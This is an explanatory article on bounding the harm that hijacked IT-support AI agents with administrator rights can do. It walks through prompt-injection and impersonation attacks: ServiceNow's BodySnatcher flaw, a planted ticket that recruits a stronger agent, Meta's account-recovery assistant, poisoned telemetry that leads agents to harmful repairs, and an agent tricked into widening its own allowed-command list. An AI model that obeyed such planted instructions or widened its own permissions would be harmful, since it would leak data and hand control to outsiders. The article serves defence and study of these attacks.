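# Limiting the damage a hijacked IT-support AI agent can do with administrator rights

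## IT-support agents, system-level privileges and what a hijack means

An IT-support agent is an AI system that diagnoses and repairs computers or user accounts by calling tools that change them. Companies use such agents for first-line help-desk work such as restarting a stopped service, resetting a password, installing a program or restoring a setting that other software has overwritten. In November 2026, for example, Microsoft described a Vulnerability Remediation Agent, then in limited public preview, for its device-management service Intune. Much of this work needs system-level privileges, which are rights to change the operating system itself and are enough to make a computer unusable. These rights belong to administrators and the internal SYSTEM account on Windows, and to the root account on Linux and macOS.

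A hijack occurs when an outsider gains the power to choose the agent's actions, by any route. Whoever deploys an agent can try to make hijacks rare and limit the harm one could do, and there are good reasons to do both. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection, a common route to a hijack, may never be fully preventable, and that designers should plan for an attacker who can use the agent's tools directly. In May 2026, the centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and four other agencies issued guidance on AI agents. The risks listed in CISA's announcement include privilege escalation, in which a program or person ends up with more rights than intended.

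### One printer ticket, from message to repair

Atomicwork's *Nobody Worked This Ticket. It Got Fixed Anyway* follows, from start to finish, the kind of ticket an employee files when the printer stops working. Atomicwork sells help-desk agents and ran the test on a Windows 11 laptop in its own systems, so this is a vendor's demonstration rather than a customer's experience.

An employee who could not add a printer wrote to a chat assistant in Microsoft Teams. The assistant asked whether the printer was an office or personal one, and whether the error came up while adding it or while printing. The conversation became a ticket, which a routing agent passed to a second agent responsible for devices. The device agent ran diagnostics on the laptop and found the print spooler (the Windows service that queues print jobs) switched off. It turned the service back on through live response, a feature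 of Microsoft's Defender security product that gives staff a command line on a remote computer. Then it logged the action and wrote to the employee. This took eleven minutes, and no technician opened the ticket.

The language model in such a system controls the laptop only indirectly, through the text it produces. It reads text such as the employee's message and the diagnostic results, and it can respond with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software around the model attaches its own credentials to the call and sends it to a privileged service already running on the laptop, which carries it out. The service can check that the request comes from an account with the right to make it, but not whether the request is a sensible response to the employee's problem.

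Amazon has tried a design that keeps more of the work on the computer itself. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop application that ran on 100 Windows machines for ten weeks. The model runs in the cloud, while components for planning, diagnosis and repair run on the machine. The application first collects evidence, such as disk usage and the busiest programs, with a limited set of diagnostic tools. It then looks up help articles and old cases, drafts a repair plan, and checks each command that would change the machine against written policies. Low-risk commands run immediately, moderate ones wait for the user's consent, and the policy engine blocks high-risk ones. The application checks the machine's health after each step and chooses reversible actions where possible. Of the eight users who left written comments at the end, several asked for the system to have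 wider permissions so that it could finish jobs by itself.

Some designs give the agent broad privileges from the start. *Aegis* (2026), which covers the security of AI voice agents, describes an example IT-support agent that can reset passwords, change contact details, request software installation and run system commands on a named machine. The agent's instructions mark the last function "IT only". Unless the software behind the function also checks who is asking, this restriction depends on the model following the label.

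The controller is everything upstream of the privileged service, and it decides the agent's next action. The term covers the model, the software that runs it, and the accounts that can instruct it.

### Where an outsider can take over

An attacker can take control of an IT-support agent as soon as it reads a ticket. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a ticket, a log or a web page, and the agent obeys them. David C explains why this is so hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, a database weakness that let text typed into a web form run as a command. Engineers fixed SQL injection by making the database treat such text as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

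*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious ticket in the Jira tracking system led the AI code editor Cursor to leak secrets, in some versions including cloud credentials from the developer's own computer. The attack required the developer to have switched off confirmation prompts. A help-desk agent that closes tickets without a technician always runs without such confirmation. Malicious text can also reach an agent from sources other than tickets. VIGIL reduces this risk by drawing its articles and past cases from collections that the company curates, but diagnostic output can still contain text chosen by an outsider, such as the name of a running program.

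An outsider does not need to trick the model if they steal the account of someone who configures the agent, the account of a staff member whose requests it acts on, or the credentials its software presents to other systems. DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* reports that the security company Elastic examined 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware from April to September 2026 and found that attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection. Elastic also confirmed 23 cases in which intruders kept access to a computer through legitimate remote-support software. These figures don't measure hijacks of IT-support agents, but they suggest how quickly attackers might use an agent's credentials if they were stored on an infected machine.

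The remaining way to hijack an agent is through its supplier. In July 2025 an outsider obtained an access token with too many rights and used it to add malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon then shipped that code to customers through its release process, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the code included instructions telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running, so it destroyed nothing. SC Media reported more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that is a cumulative total, not the number of people who installed the bad release. Because Amazon Q is a coding assistant, this incident too is evidence about the route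 rather than about IT-support agents themselves. An IT-support agent that updates automatically from its vendor is exposed to the same kind of attack, and it often has more rights.

### Levels of authority

What a hijacker can do depends on the account the agent's tools run under. A standard user can run programs and change their own files, but not the operating system or other people's files. That is still enough to delete or leak all of the user's work. An administrator can also install drivers, replace system files, create accounts and turn off protective software.

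Windows has a prompt called User Account Control that asks for consent before a program uses administrator rights. The prompt is weaker than it looks. According to Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, Microsoft downgraded it from a hard boundary to a security feature soon after introducing it, so fixing ways around it stopped being a priority. Microsoft has built a successor, Administrator Protection, but as of 1 December 2025 had disabled it because of an application compatibility problem.

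Windows runs many of its own services under the SYSTEM account. According to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*, this account has extensive privileges on the computer, including those of the administrators' group, and acts as the computer on the network. So a hijacked tool running as SYSTEM can also contact other machines using the computer's identity.

Layers of software lie below the accounts. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory and hardware, and many drivers load into it. A hypervisor sits beneath the kernel and runs virtual machines; Windows can also use one to isolate a small protected area from its own kernel. Firmware is code on the computer's chips that starts before any operating system, so tampering with it can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

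An organisation can configure, update or erase all its computers from a central management console, and whoever controls the console can usually act with SYSTEM rights on every one of them. For example, Microsoft's *Automate issue resolution using remediation scripts* explains how to fix a stopped print spooler through Intune. The administrator uploads one script that detects the fault and another that repairs it, leaves them set to run as SYSTEM, picks a group of devices, and sets a schedule, which can be as frequent as hourly. A similar repair in Atomicwork's test reached one laptop, but this one reaches every computer in the group, and a harmful script would too. The wipe of Stryker's computers in March 2026, which involved no hijacked AI agent, went through a console of this kind.

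### What each class of action can destroy

The table sorts the powers of an IT-support agent by what their misuse would do.

| Action class | Effect of misuse | Machines reached | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System files | The computer fails to start, or runs altered programs | One at a time, unless the change goes through the console | Usually, by reinstalling; someone may have to visit the machine |
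| Drivers | Crashes at start-up, or hostile code in the kernel | One, or every machine that receives the package | Usually, but a machine that cannot start cannot download the fix |
| Security settings | Protection and logging stop, so later actions go unseen | One, or all machines under a shared policy | The setting, yes; whatever happened in the meantime, no |
| Accounts | Staff lose access, or an intruder gains lasting access | One for a local account; potentially all for a company-wide one | Mostly, if a separate emergency administrator account survives |
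| Data | Deletion, scrambling or theft of files | The machine, plus any shared or cloud storage it can reach | Deletion, if a backup survives; theft, never |
| Backups | No visible harm on the day, but other losses become permanent | Every machine that depends on the backup store | Only from another copy outside the agent's reach |
| Fleet commands | Mass erasure, reconfiguration or script execution | Up to every enrolled machine | Machine by machine; erased files only from backup |

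A function that runs arbitrary commands, like the one in *Aegis*, belongs in every row that its account's rights allow. Vendors know about the issue in the last column. Microsoft tells administrators that repair scripts should not make irreversible changes without validation, and Atomicwork writes that restarting a print spooler is safely reversible but that many other actions are not and should wait for a human. This advice is sound, but a hijacked controller won't follow it, so another component has to block the action.

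### Why the machine's own rules do not bind its administrator

Blocking commands on the computer itself fails when the agent has administrator rights, because an administrator can edit a settings file that lists permitted commands or stop a local service that rejects the rest.

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in October 2024, lists the security boundaries that the company undertakes to defend with updates. The list includes the boundary between an ordinary user's program and the kernel, but for the normal Windows kernel, Microsoft states that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary". Microsoft reasons that administrators are part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that everything else relies on to behave correctly. They can turn off security features and uninstall security updates, so isolating the kernel from them would achieve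 little.

Microsoft makes only limited promises to fix bypasses of several tools that might be used to restrain an agent. It classes User Account Control, the application blocker AppLocker and Defender's folder protection as defence in depth, meaning that they help but Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses. It does promise to fix flaws in its stronger application control feature, except where the bypass needs administrative rights, which the agent already has.

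The problem also arises when an agent lacks administrator rights. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, in which planted instructions led it to edit its own settings file. One version of the attack added commands to the list that Amp could run without asking. The agent needed only write access to the settings file to do this.

An enforcement point is a component that refuses forbidden actions and that the agent cannot change with its own rights. One option is to run the agent as a standard user and have it pass requests to a broker, a small trusted program that holds the privileges and performs only listed operations. Protection can also sit beneath the operating system. Microsoft treats the isolation of the Secure Kernel, which runs in the hypervisor's protected area, as a boundary even against administrators. This protects certain secrets and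 checks from administrators but does not stop them from deleting ordinary files.

Alternatively, the rule can be kept on another system. Live response shows how this might work. Microsoft lets only accounts with a particular permission over the Defender portal's settings allow scripts that lack a valid digital signature. An agent whose account can run scripts but lacks that permission cannot lift the restriction, whatever its privileges on the laptop. However, the signature check covers only PowerShell scripts, and live response can also run Bash scripts. If the agent's account administers the portal, the rule has to be kept somewhere the portal's administrator cannot change it.

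Christodorescu and colleagues want enforcement to be deterministic, with the same request always getting the same answer, because a guard that is right 99% of the time leaves a 1% that an attacker can search for. The policy engine that Ahuja and colleagues built meets that standard, but a second language model that reviews the first does not. However, the engine runs on the same computer that the agent repairs, so it counts as an enforcement point only if no permitted action, or series of them, could alter the policies or stop the engine. The pilot measured speed, answer quality and user satisfaction, but did not test the system against attacks.

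Restricting the agent's privileges can also block legitimate repairs, as the printer ticket shows. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly to a ticket from an ordinary employee, the rule leaves the agent unable to switch the print spooler back on, because the employee couldn't do so either. A broker solves this by letting the employee's request trigger that one repair and nothing else. But somebody has to write the list of permitted repairs, and Christodorescu and colleagues note how hard it is to write a policy in advance for tasks that arrive in ordinary language. This is easier for help desks than for most, since so many of their tickets repeat. A fixed list will still fall short for unusual faults, and users will press for wider permissions in those cases.

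### The damage bound

The damage bound is the most harm a hijacked controller could do before it is stopped, after recovery is counted. A rough estimate takes each class of action in the table and works out two quantities:

targets hit = min(targets reachable, rate × time to stop)

loss = targets hit × cost left after recovery

The bound is the sum of the losses over all classes. Targets may be computers, accounts, databases or anything else the action affects. The rate is how many of them the agent can hit per minute. Time to stop runs from the first harmful action until the agent's authority no longer works. The formula uses "min" because an agent cannot hit more targets than exist.

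In this hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 laptops, and a hijacked agent needs two minutes to ruin one in a live response session. Each ruined laptop costs $500 after recovery, and the security team needs 30 minutes to stop the agent. The example uses Microsoft's actual limits on live response, which are five simultaneous sessions per user and 50 in total.

| Route | Laptops per minute | Laptops hit in 30 minutes | Loss |
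|---|---|---|---|
| Live response, one account | 2.5 | 75 | $37,500 |
| Live response, ten accounts | 25 | 750 | $375,000 |
| Fleet command, no limit | 1,000 | 10,000 (all) | $5,000,000 |
| Fleet command, limited to 100 laptops an hour | 1.7 | 50 | $25,000 |

Stopping the agent after 15 minutes instead of 30 halves the loss in the live response rows. It makes no difference for the unlimited fleet command, which has reached every laptop after ten minutes. A faster response team would reduce that loss only if it acted within those ten minutes. Limiting how quickly the command can reach laptops would also help, as long as the agent's account can't raise the limit.

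The time needed to stop a hijacked agent's actions is easy to underestimate. Microsoft warns that cancelling a live response command in the portal does not stop it on the device, so a change already under way may continue, and a script can run for up to 30 minutes. If the agent has already assigned a repair script to a group of machines, the script stays in the console after someone disables the agent's account, and the time to stop includes the time until somebody withdraws it. The delay can be much longer with a compromised update. AWS published its bulletin six days after the bad Amazon Q release, which SC Media dates to 17 July 2025. An upper bound on the loss also needs the worst plausible value for each input, because using the average time to stop gives something closer to a typical loss.

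The formula works poorly for a single shared target. A company's identity system, which controls who can sign in to everything else, counts as one target, and the agent can hit it with its first action. Lowering the rate or responding faster doesn't prevent that. The cost term then has to account for all the harm to every person and machine that depends on the system, so the estimate is only as good as someone's guess at that figure.

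Adding up the classes separately can also underestimate the total, because they affect each other. Deleting the backups makes every later file loss more damaging, and switching off logging makes everything else take longer to stop. Where the agent's rights allow these actions, a careful estimate would assume that the hijacker takes them first and calculate the other rows with no backups or alarms.

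Stolen data fits worst because the recovery term assumes that money and effort can put things back, and nobody can recall a copied file. A company can change stolen passwords to limit their later use, but it can't change the contents of a leaked contract or medical record. Copying also leaves the original in place and the computer working normally, so there may be no obvious first harmful action from which to start timing.

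## ServiceNow, 2025–2026: outsiders direct a help-desk agent

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which large organisations run their help desks. Employees use it to report faults, order equipment and reset passwords. Each customer has its own copy, called an instance, which holds the tickets, the user accounts and the roles that set what each user may do. The company's AI product, Now Assist, adds agents that can read and change those records. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, found two ways that people without the necessary authority could direct these agents.

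Both findings come from a researcher's demonstrations, not attacks on a customer. The agents changed records inside ServiceNow but did not touch files on laptops, so the findings are evidence about the accounts and data an IT-support agent can reach, not about its ability to break an operating system. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow has confirmed the main facts of both findings.

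### BodySnatcher: an administrator account for the price of an email address

A flaw that Costello named BodySnatcher let someone with no login act as any user of a company's ServiceNow instance. The attacker needed only that user's email address and could then have an AI agent create a new administrator account.

The flaw began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which matches each message to a workflow that a developer wrote in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Companies can connect Virtual Agent to outside applications such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, so the platform has to check whether a message really comes from a connected application and which ServiceNow user wrote it.

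ServiceNow had added connections that let outside software exchange messages with its AI agents, and AppOmni found that these connections checked both the application and the user poorly. An application proved that it was genuine by presenting a fixed secret, but the secret was the same in every customer's instance, so anyone who learned it could contact any instance where these connections were active. The platform identified the user by an email address, without a second proof such as a code from the user's phone, and treated everything that followed as coming from the owner of that address.

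On its own, this failure to check identity did little harm, because the old chatbot could only follow prepared workflows. An impostor could at most message the human support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to set up an account for a contractor. The impostor could not read their replies, which went to an address the company had configured beforehand.

The AI agents made the flaw critical. The same connection also gave access to an internal workflow that starts AI agents. Costello found that an agent would run if it was switched on and the user had permission to use it, although customers generally believed it could run only in channels where someone had deployed it. The impostor had the permissions of the user they impersonated.

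ServiceNow also shipped the product with an example agent, the Record Management AI agent, which could create a record in any table of the instance's database. On this platform, user accounts and role assignments are both records, so a request to create two records was enough to make a new administrator. Costello then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" process and logged in.

The old chatbot differs from the records agent in much the same way as a broker differs from a tool that runs arbitrary commands. An impostor who reached the chatbot could choose from a short predefined list, while one who reached the records agent could write anything the impersonated user was allowed to write.

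AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install the fix themselves. The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026 through MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In that entry, ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and classed it as "execution with unnecessary privileges", a label that fits the over-powerful agent better than the weak identity check.

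There is no sign that anyone used BodySnatcher against a customer. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and on 14 January CISA entered exploitation as "none" in the record MITRE publishes. This does not rule out an attack. The platform processed an impostor's requests under the impersonated user's identity, so an attack might have been hard to tell from that user's own work. ServiceNow also probably knows less about copies that customers run themselves.

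The attack could have reached many organisations because the secret and the identifiers for the example agent and the administrator role were the same for every customer. An attacker would not have had to study each company separately, and the MITRE entry lists the attack as automatable. In the damage-bound formula, the number of reachable targets would then count organisations, not just the accounts inside one. AppOmni reports that nearly half of its customers among the hundred largest US companies use Now Assist and Virtual Agent, though only those with the vulnerable connections active would have been exposed.

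### A planted ticket that recruits a stronger agent

Costello's other finding, which The Hacker News (2025) reported that November, is an attack that needs no false identity. He calls it second-order prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions into a record, without ever talking to the agent, and waits for an agent working for someone with more rights to read them.

For the test, Costello deployed several of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One could read, summarise and categorise incident tickets. Another, a version of the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions to fetch the text of a restricted ticket.

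The administrator then asked the categorising agent to deal with the new ticket. That agent had no tool for changing records, so the platform found the records agent and passed the job to it. The records agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, more elaborate instructions led an agent to give the administrator role to the attacker's account, or to email the contents of records to an outside address. The tests show that such attacks can work, but AppOmni does not report how often they did. Controlled experiments on planted instructions are a better guide to the success rate.

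According to AppOmni, three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- The language model behind the conversation supported agent discovery, the feature that lets the platform look for another agent when the current one can't finish a task. Both of the models that customers could choose as the default supported it.
- Agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team automatically, often without the customer realising, and agents on a team can call on each other.
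- Each agent became "discoverable" when someone published it, which allowed the platform to pick it for a task.

Another default determined whose rights the agents used. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent normally runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles of whoever started it. The administrator had started the conversation, so the categorising agent and the records agent both ran with the administrator's rights. The recruited agent, which CyberScoop describes as more powerful, had more powerful tools but the same rights. An auditor who compared only the two agents' roles in that conversation would have found no difference.

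ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the risk. The company has a point, because agents that can't call on each other are less useful, and customers can change the settings. But a customer who hasn't noticed that its agents share a team is unlikely to look for documentation about the risk. ServiceNow could fix BodySnatcher in its hosted instances with one update, but here it left each customer to find and change its own settings.

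### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person directing it and lets that person use the authority to do something they could not do themselves. Suppose a shared program is allowed to write to a company's billing file, and any employee can tell the program where to save its output. An employee without access to the billing file names that file as the destination, and the program overwrites the file. This breaks no access rule, because the program has permission to write there. The design is at fault because it checks the program's permissions but not whether the person asking should benefit from them.

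In the planted-ticket case, ServiceNow's access rules stopped the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket directly. But when the records agent opened the same ticket, the platform checked the administrator's roles and allowed it. The platform tracked who had started the conversation, but not whose words had led to each request. The model could not reliably supply that information either, given the single stream of text that David C describes.

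In BodySnatcher, the confusion arose before any language model was involved. The component that linked outside messages to ServiceNow accounts had the authority to decide who a user was, and an outsider could use it by supplying an email address. The agent then obeyed what appeared to be an administrator. A model better at spotting planted instructions would not have helped much, since a real administrator might also ask for a new account with administrator rights.

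### Which remedies would have worked

The table assesses five commonly recommended remedies against the two attacks. It also assesses role masking, a ServiceNow feature that limits the roles an agent can borrow. The verdicts are inferences from how the attacks worked, not results from repeating the attacks with each remedy in place.

| Remedy | BodySnatcher | Planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the requester outside the model | Stops it | No effect |
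| Run with the requester's rights | No effect | No effect if the requester is the administrator; stops it if the ticket's author counts |
| Role masking | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |
| Separate agents into groups | No effect | Stops the tested version |
| Remove unused agents | Stops the tested version | No effect if both agents are in use |
| Require approval | No effect | Reduces the chance of success |

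**Verifying the requester.** AppOmni concludes that requiring a second proof of identity when the platform links a message to an account would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. To require one, customers must change a setting and also make sure that the script that links the accounts carries out the check. Requiring staff to log in through the company's central sign-on system would not have helped, because the attacker could have told the agent to open another way in, or done the damage through the agent without ever logging in.

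Both of BodySnatcher's faulty checks were ordinary code outside the model. An attacker can't get past such a check by persuading the model, but the check still has to require something that an outsider doesn't have. Even a perfect identity check would not have stopped the planted ticket attack, because the administrator and the ordinary user were both who they claimed to be.

By default, ServiceNow gives an agent the rights of the person who starts it. This didn't stop BodySnatcher, because the platform misidentified that person. It also didn't stop the planted ticket, because the platform treated the administrator as the requester, although the harmful request came from the ticket's author.

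David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is reading, would have stopped the leak. Under that rule, an agent reading the ordinary user's text could not have opened the restricted ticket, because the user could not. The rule has a drawback here too, because an agent that categorises tickets may need to change fields that the people who file them cannot change. It would need a narrow exception for that job.

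Role masking is a less strict version of the same idea. Under the rules in ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, an agent may use only roles that the person invoking it holds and that also appear on a list approved for the agent. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* warns that without a mask, the agent inherits all of that person's roles. If a mask had limited the records agent to a role for handling tickets, the agent could not have created an administrator, even on a real administrator's orders. The impostor in BodySnatcher could still have read or altered tickets.

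A mask would have helped less against the planted ticket. It could have prevented the version of the attack that granted the administrator role, but probably not the leak, because an agent that works on everyone's tickets needs a role that lets it read them.

Customers can easily leave gaps in this protection. ServiceNow notes that people often confuse the list of users who may start an agent with a limit on what the agent can do once started. The list doesn't stop an impostor whom the platform takes for an administrator. Masks also don't apply to an agent that runs under its own fixed account, which ServiceNow calls an "AI user" and offers for jobs that need more rights than the requester has. Separate identities for agents have other advantages, but if the fixed account has strong roles, any low-privileged person allowed to start the agent can again use it as a confused deputy.

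A mask can also enforce limits only if the roles it leaves the agent do not include the right to edit masks. Masks also depend on the platform they are part of being secure. Rapid7 lists a later ServiceNow flaw, with the maximum severity of 10, that could in certain circumstances let someone without a login run code in the platform. ServiceNow has fixed it and knows of no malicious use, but an attacker who can run code in the platform might not need an agent's permissions at all.

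AppOmni recommends putting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. In the test, the categorising agent could still have read the planted instructions, but no other agent on its team could have changed a record for it. The protection depends on how customers set up the teams. If a task needs one agent to read outsiders' text and another to write records, both have to be on the same team, and an attacker can still use a planted ticket to exploit whatever they can do together.

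In BodySnatcher, the attacker named the records agent directly instead of relying on another agent to find it, so how the agents were grouped into teams made no difference, and turning off the "discoverable" setting wouldn't have helped.

**Removing unused agents.** The records agent that Costello used in BodySnatcher came with the product and could run even in companies that had never deployed it to a channel. Switching it off would have stopped his demonstration. An attacker could have looked for a powerful agent that the company had built itself, but would first have had to find its identifier, which would vary by customer. The impersonation flaw would have remained, so an impostor could still have messaged the support staff.

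A ServiceNow tool flags agents that have gone unused for more than 90 days, so customers can find ones to remove. Ninety days is a long time to leave a powerful example agent running, so switching such agents off at installation would be safer. AppOmni also advises reviewing any new agent before it goes live, since a customer can build one as powerful as the example that ServiceNow removed.

**Requiring approval.** ServiceNow can run a tool in "supervised" mode, which requires a person to approve each action. The tool that created records in BodySnatcher was already in this mode. The agent asked the supposed administrator for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. The impostor couldn't see these questions but sent approval anyway. An approval step adds protection only when the approval has to come from someone the requester can't impersonate.

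With the planted ticket, the approval request would have gone to the real administrator, who might have wondered why categorising a ticket involved copying text from another one. AppOmni found that the attack worked only when the tools ran without supervision. Approval still relies on the administrator reading each request carefully, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows. Supervision can also be overridden by a setting, off by default in ServiceNow, that makes any agent with at least one unsupervised tool run all its tools unsupervised. The harder problem is commercial, since companies buy help-desk agents partly so that technicians don't have to handle routine tickets, and a technician who must approve every change is still handling them.

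No remedy in the table stops every form of both attacks. A company facing both would need at least a reliable identity check on incoming requests and a limit on what an agent can do while it handles text from less privileged people.

### Meta's support assistant: the missing check in real use

An identity failure like BodySnatcher's did affect the public in 2026. Meta had introduced an AI assistant to help people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. At the end of May, instructions for misusing it spread on Telegram, and attackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official (Krebs on Security, 2026).

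The attackers simply asked the assistant to use their own email address for someone else's account, and received a password-reset link. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter, *Incident Notification* (2026), that the AI tool worked as intended, and blamed a bug in separate code that failed to check that the address belonged to the account. Willison (2026) instead objects to giving a support bot the power to complete an account recovery at all, and doubts that the case counts as prompt injection.

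The two explanations are compatible. A working check in the code that sends the link would have stopped the attack even if the assistant accepted the attacker's request. If the assistant had been unable to trigger a reset, the missing check would have been harmless. Separating agents into groups would not have helped, because the assistant could trigger the reset without another agent. Running the assistant with the requester's rights would not have helped either, because the system never established who the requester was.

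Meta reported 20,225 people affected, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The true number may be lower, since Meta says in its Nebraska letter that owners may have opened some of the accounts it counted there themselves. Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, protected people. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites security researchers who said attackers also got into accounts that had it, while Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts without it.

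Meta disabled the assistant and cancelled the outstanding reset links on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the start of the affected period to 17 April, about 44 days earlier. Engadget relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

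## Tests of how often privileged agents obey planted instructions

Costello's planted ticket showed that such an attack can work on a help-desk agent, but not how often. To measure that, researchers run an agent many times on tasks that contain planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for recent models range from about 0.1% to more than 90%, and much of that gap comes from differences between the tests.

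### Agents with working cloud and file tools

Some of the highest rates come from a test that gave agents real tools, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used simplified imitations. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, a sandbox that connects a language model to ten existing tool servers, which are programs that let a model operate other services. The servers offer a total of 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud machines and databases, editing local files and handling email.

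A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which need 5.67 tools each on average, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. The malicious requests are meant to leak data, destroy it, disrupt infrastructure, tamper with people's work records or use up resources. Zhang and colleagues paired every ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones and planted the malicious ones as if they came from outside content. This made 500 attack cases for each model in each of two modes.

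In ReAct mode, the model chooses a tool, reads the result and then chooses the next tool. In plan-and-execute mode, it writes a complete plan at the start and works through it.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models, probably because an instruction that appears partway through a job is easier to recognise as foreign when it can be compared with an existing plan. An IT-support agent would benefit less, because it usually can't plan a repair until it has read the ticket and the diagnostic results, and an attacker may have planted instructions in either. Amazon's VIGIL, for example, collects evidence before it drafts a plan.

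Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models did no better because they are good at following complex instructions, including an attacker's. The same skill would explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved most when they had a plan to follow. This is plausible, but the experiment covered only four models and did not test the explanation directly. With 500 cases each, chance could move a rate by two or three percentage points in either direction. The ReAct results therefore give little reason to rank GPT-5 below Qwen3-Max, though they do show that general ability gave no protection.

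The models were somewhat more careful with actions that looked irreversible and often asked for confirmation first. GPT-5 carried out 68% of the attacks on infrastructure in plan-and-execute mode, compared with 90% in ReAct mode. Such attacks could take a company's servers offline.

Zhang and colleagues gave the models powerful tools but no added defences, so their figures don't describe a finished product. They also don't explain whether an agent had to complete the harmful action, or only begin it, for an attack to count.

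### A false diagnosis instead of an order

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it an order. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that look after servers and diagnose faults from telemetry, the records that computers keep of their own errors, performance and traffic. An outsider can put text into these records without a login, because websites often log part of the text in a faulty request.

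The researchers sent faulty requests to test websites so that the logs came to contain a made-up explanation of the errors, along with a harmful repair. The errors also set off an alert, which started the agent. The attack aimed at one of three repairs:

- adding an untrusted source of software, from which an attacker could install any program
- replacing a service with an older version that has known security flaws
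- weakening a security setting, for example by turning off encryption for the system's health checks

Pasquini and colleagues combined these repairs with three test websites, two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each combination five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel-booking site where the attacker could insert text only into records of web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1, the stronger model, and 96% of the time against the older GPT-4o.

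A trial counted as a success if the agent's answer matched the attacker's repair, even if no one applied it. An engineer applying the repairs might catch some of the bad ones. But the agents often added correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact server software version, and these would make a false diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer.

Pasquini and colleagues also planted the same repairs using ten well-known prompt-injection phrasings, which explicitly tell the model to do something else. All of these attacks failed, and in more than half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. A test that used only familiar phrasings would have made these agents look safe. Prompt-injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta, also failed to catch the false diagnoses.

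The researchers then built a filter, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. To set it up, they sent a unique marker through every part of a website that accepts input, searched the telemetry for it, and made templates of the records where it appeared. When a record matches a template, the filter replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12" and leaves the rest alone. The researchers repeated their original attacks with the filter on, and none succeeded. The agents still did their normal work about as well as before.

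The filter doesn't judge whether text is malicious, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. It can still miss a place where outside text enters or a record too irregular for a template, and it doesn't stop attacks through other channels, such as a malicious tool. Pasquini and colleagues did not report attacks redesigned to beat it.

A help desk could use such a filter on its diagnostic logs, because an IT-support agent can usually diagnose server faults without the text that visitors typed. It could not use the filter on its tickets, because the agent often relies mainly on the employee's description of the problem.

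### Planted text that damages the operating system

Computer-use agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether text planted on a web page could lead such an agent to harm the computer it was working on. They connected a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site.

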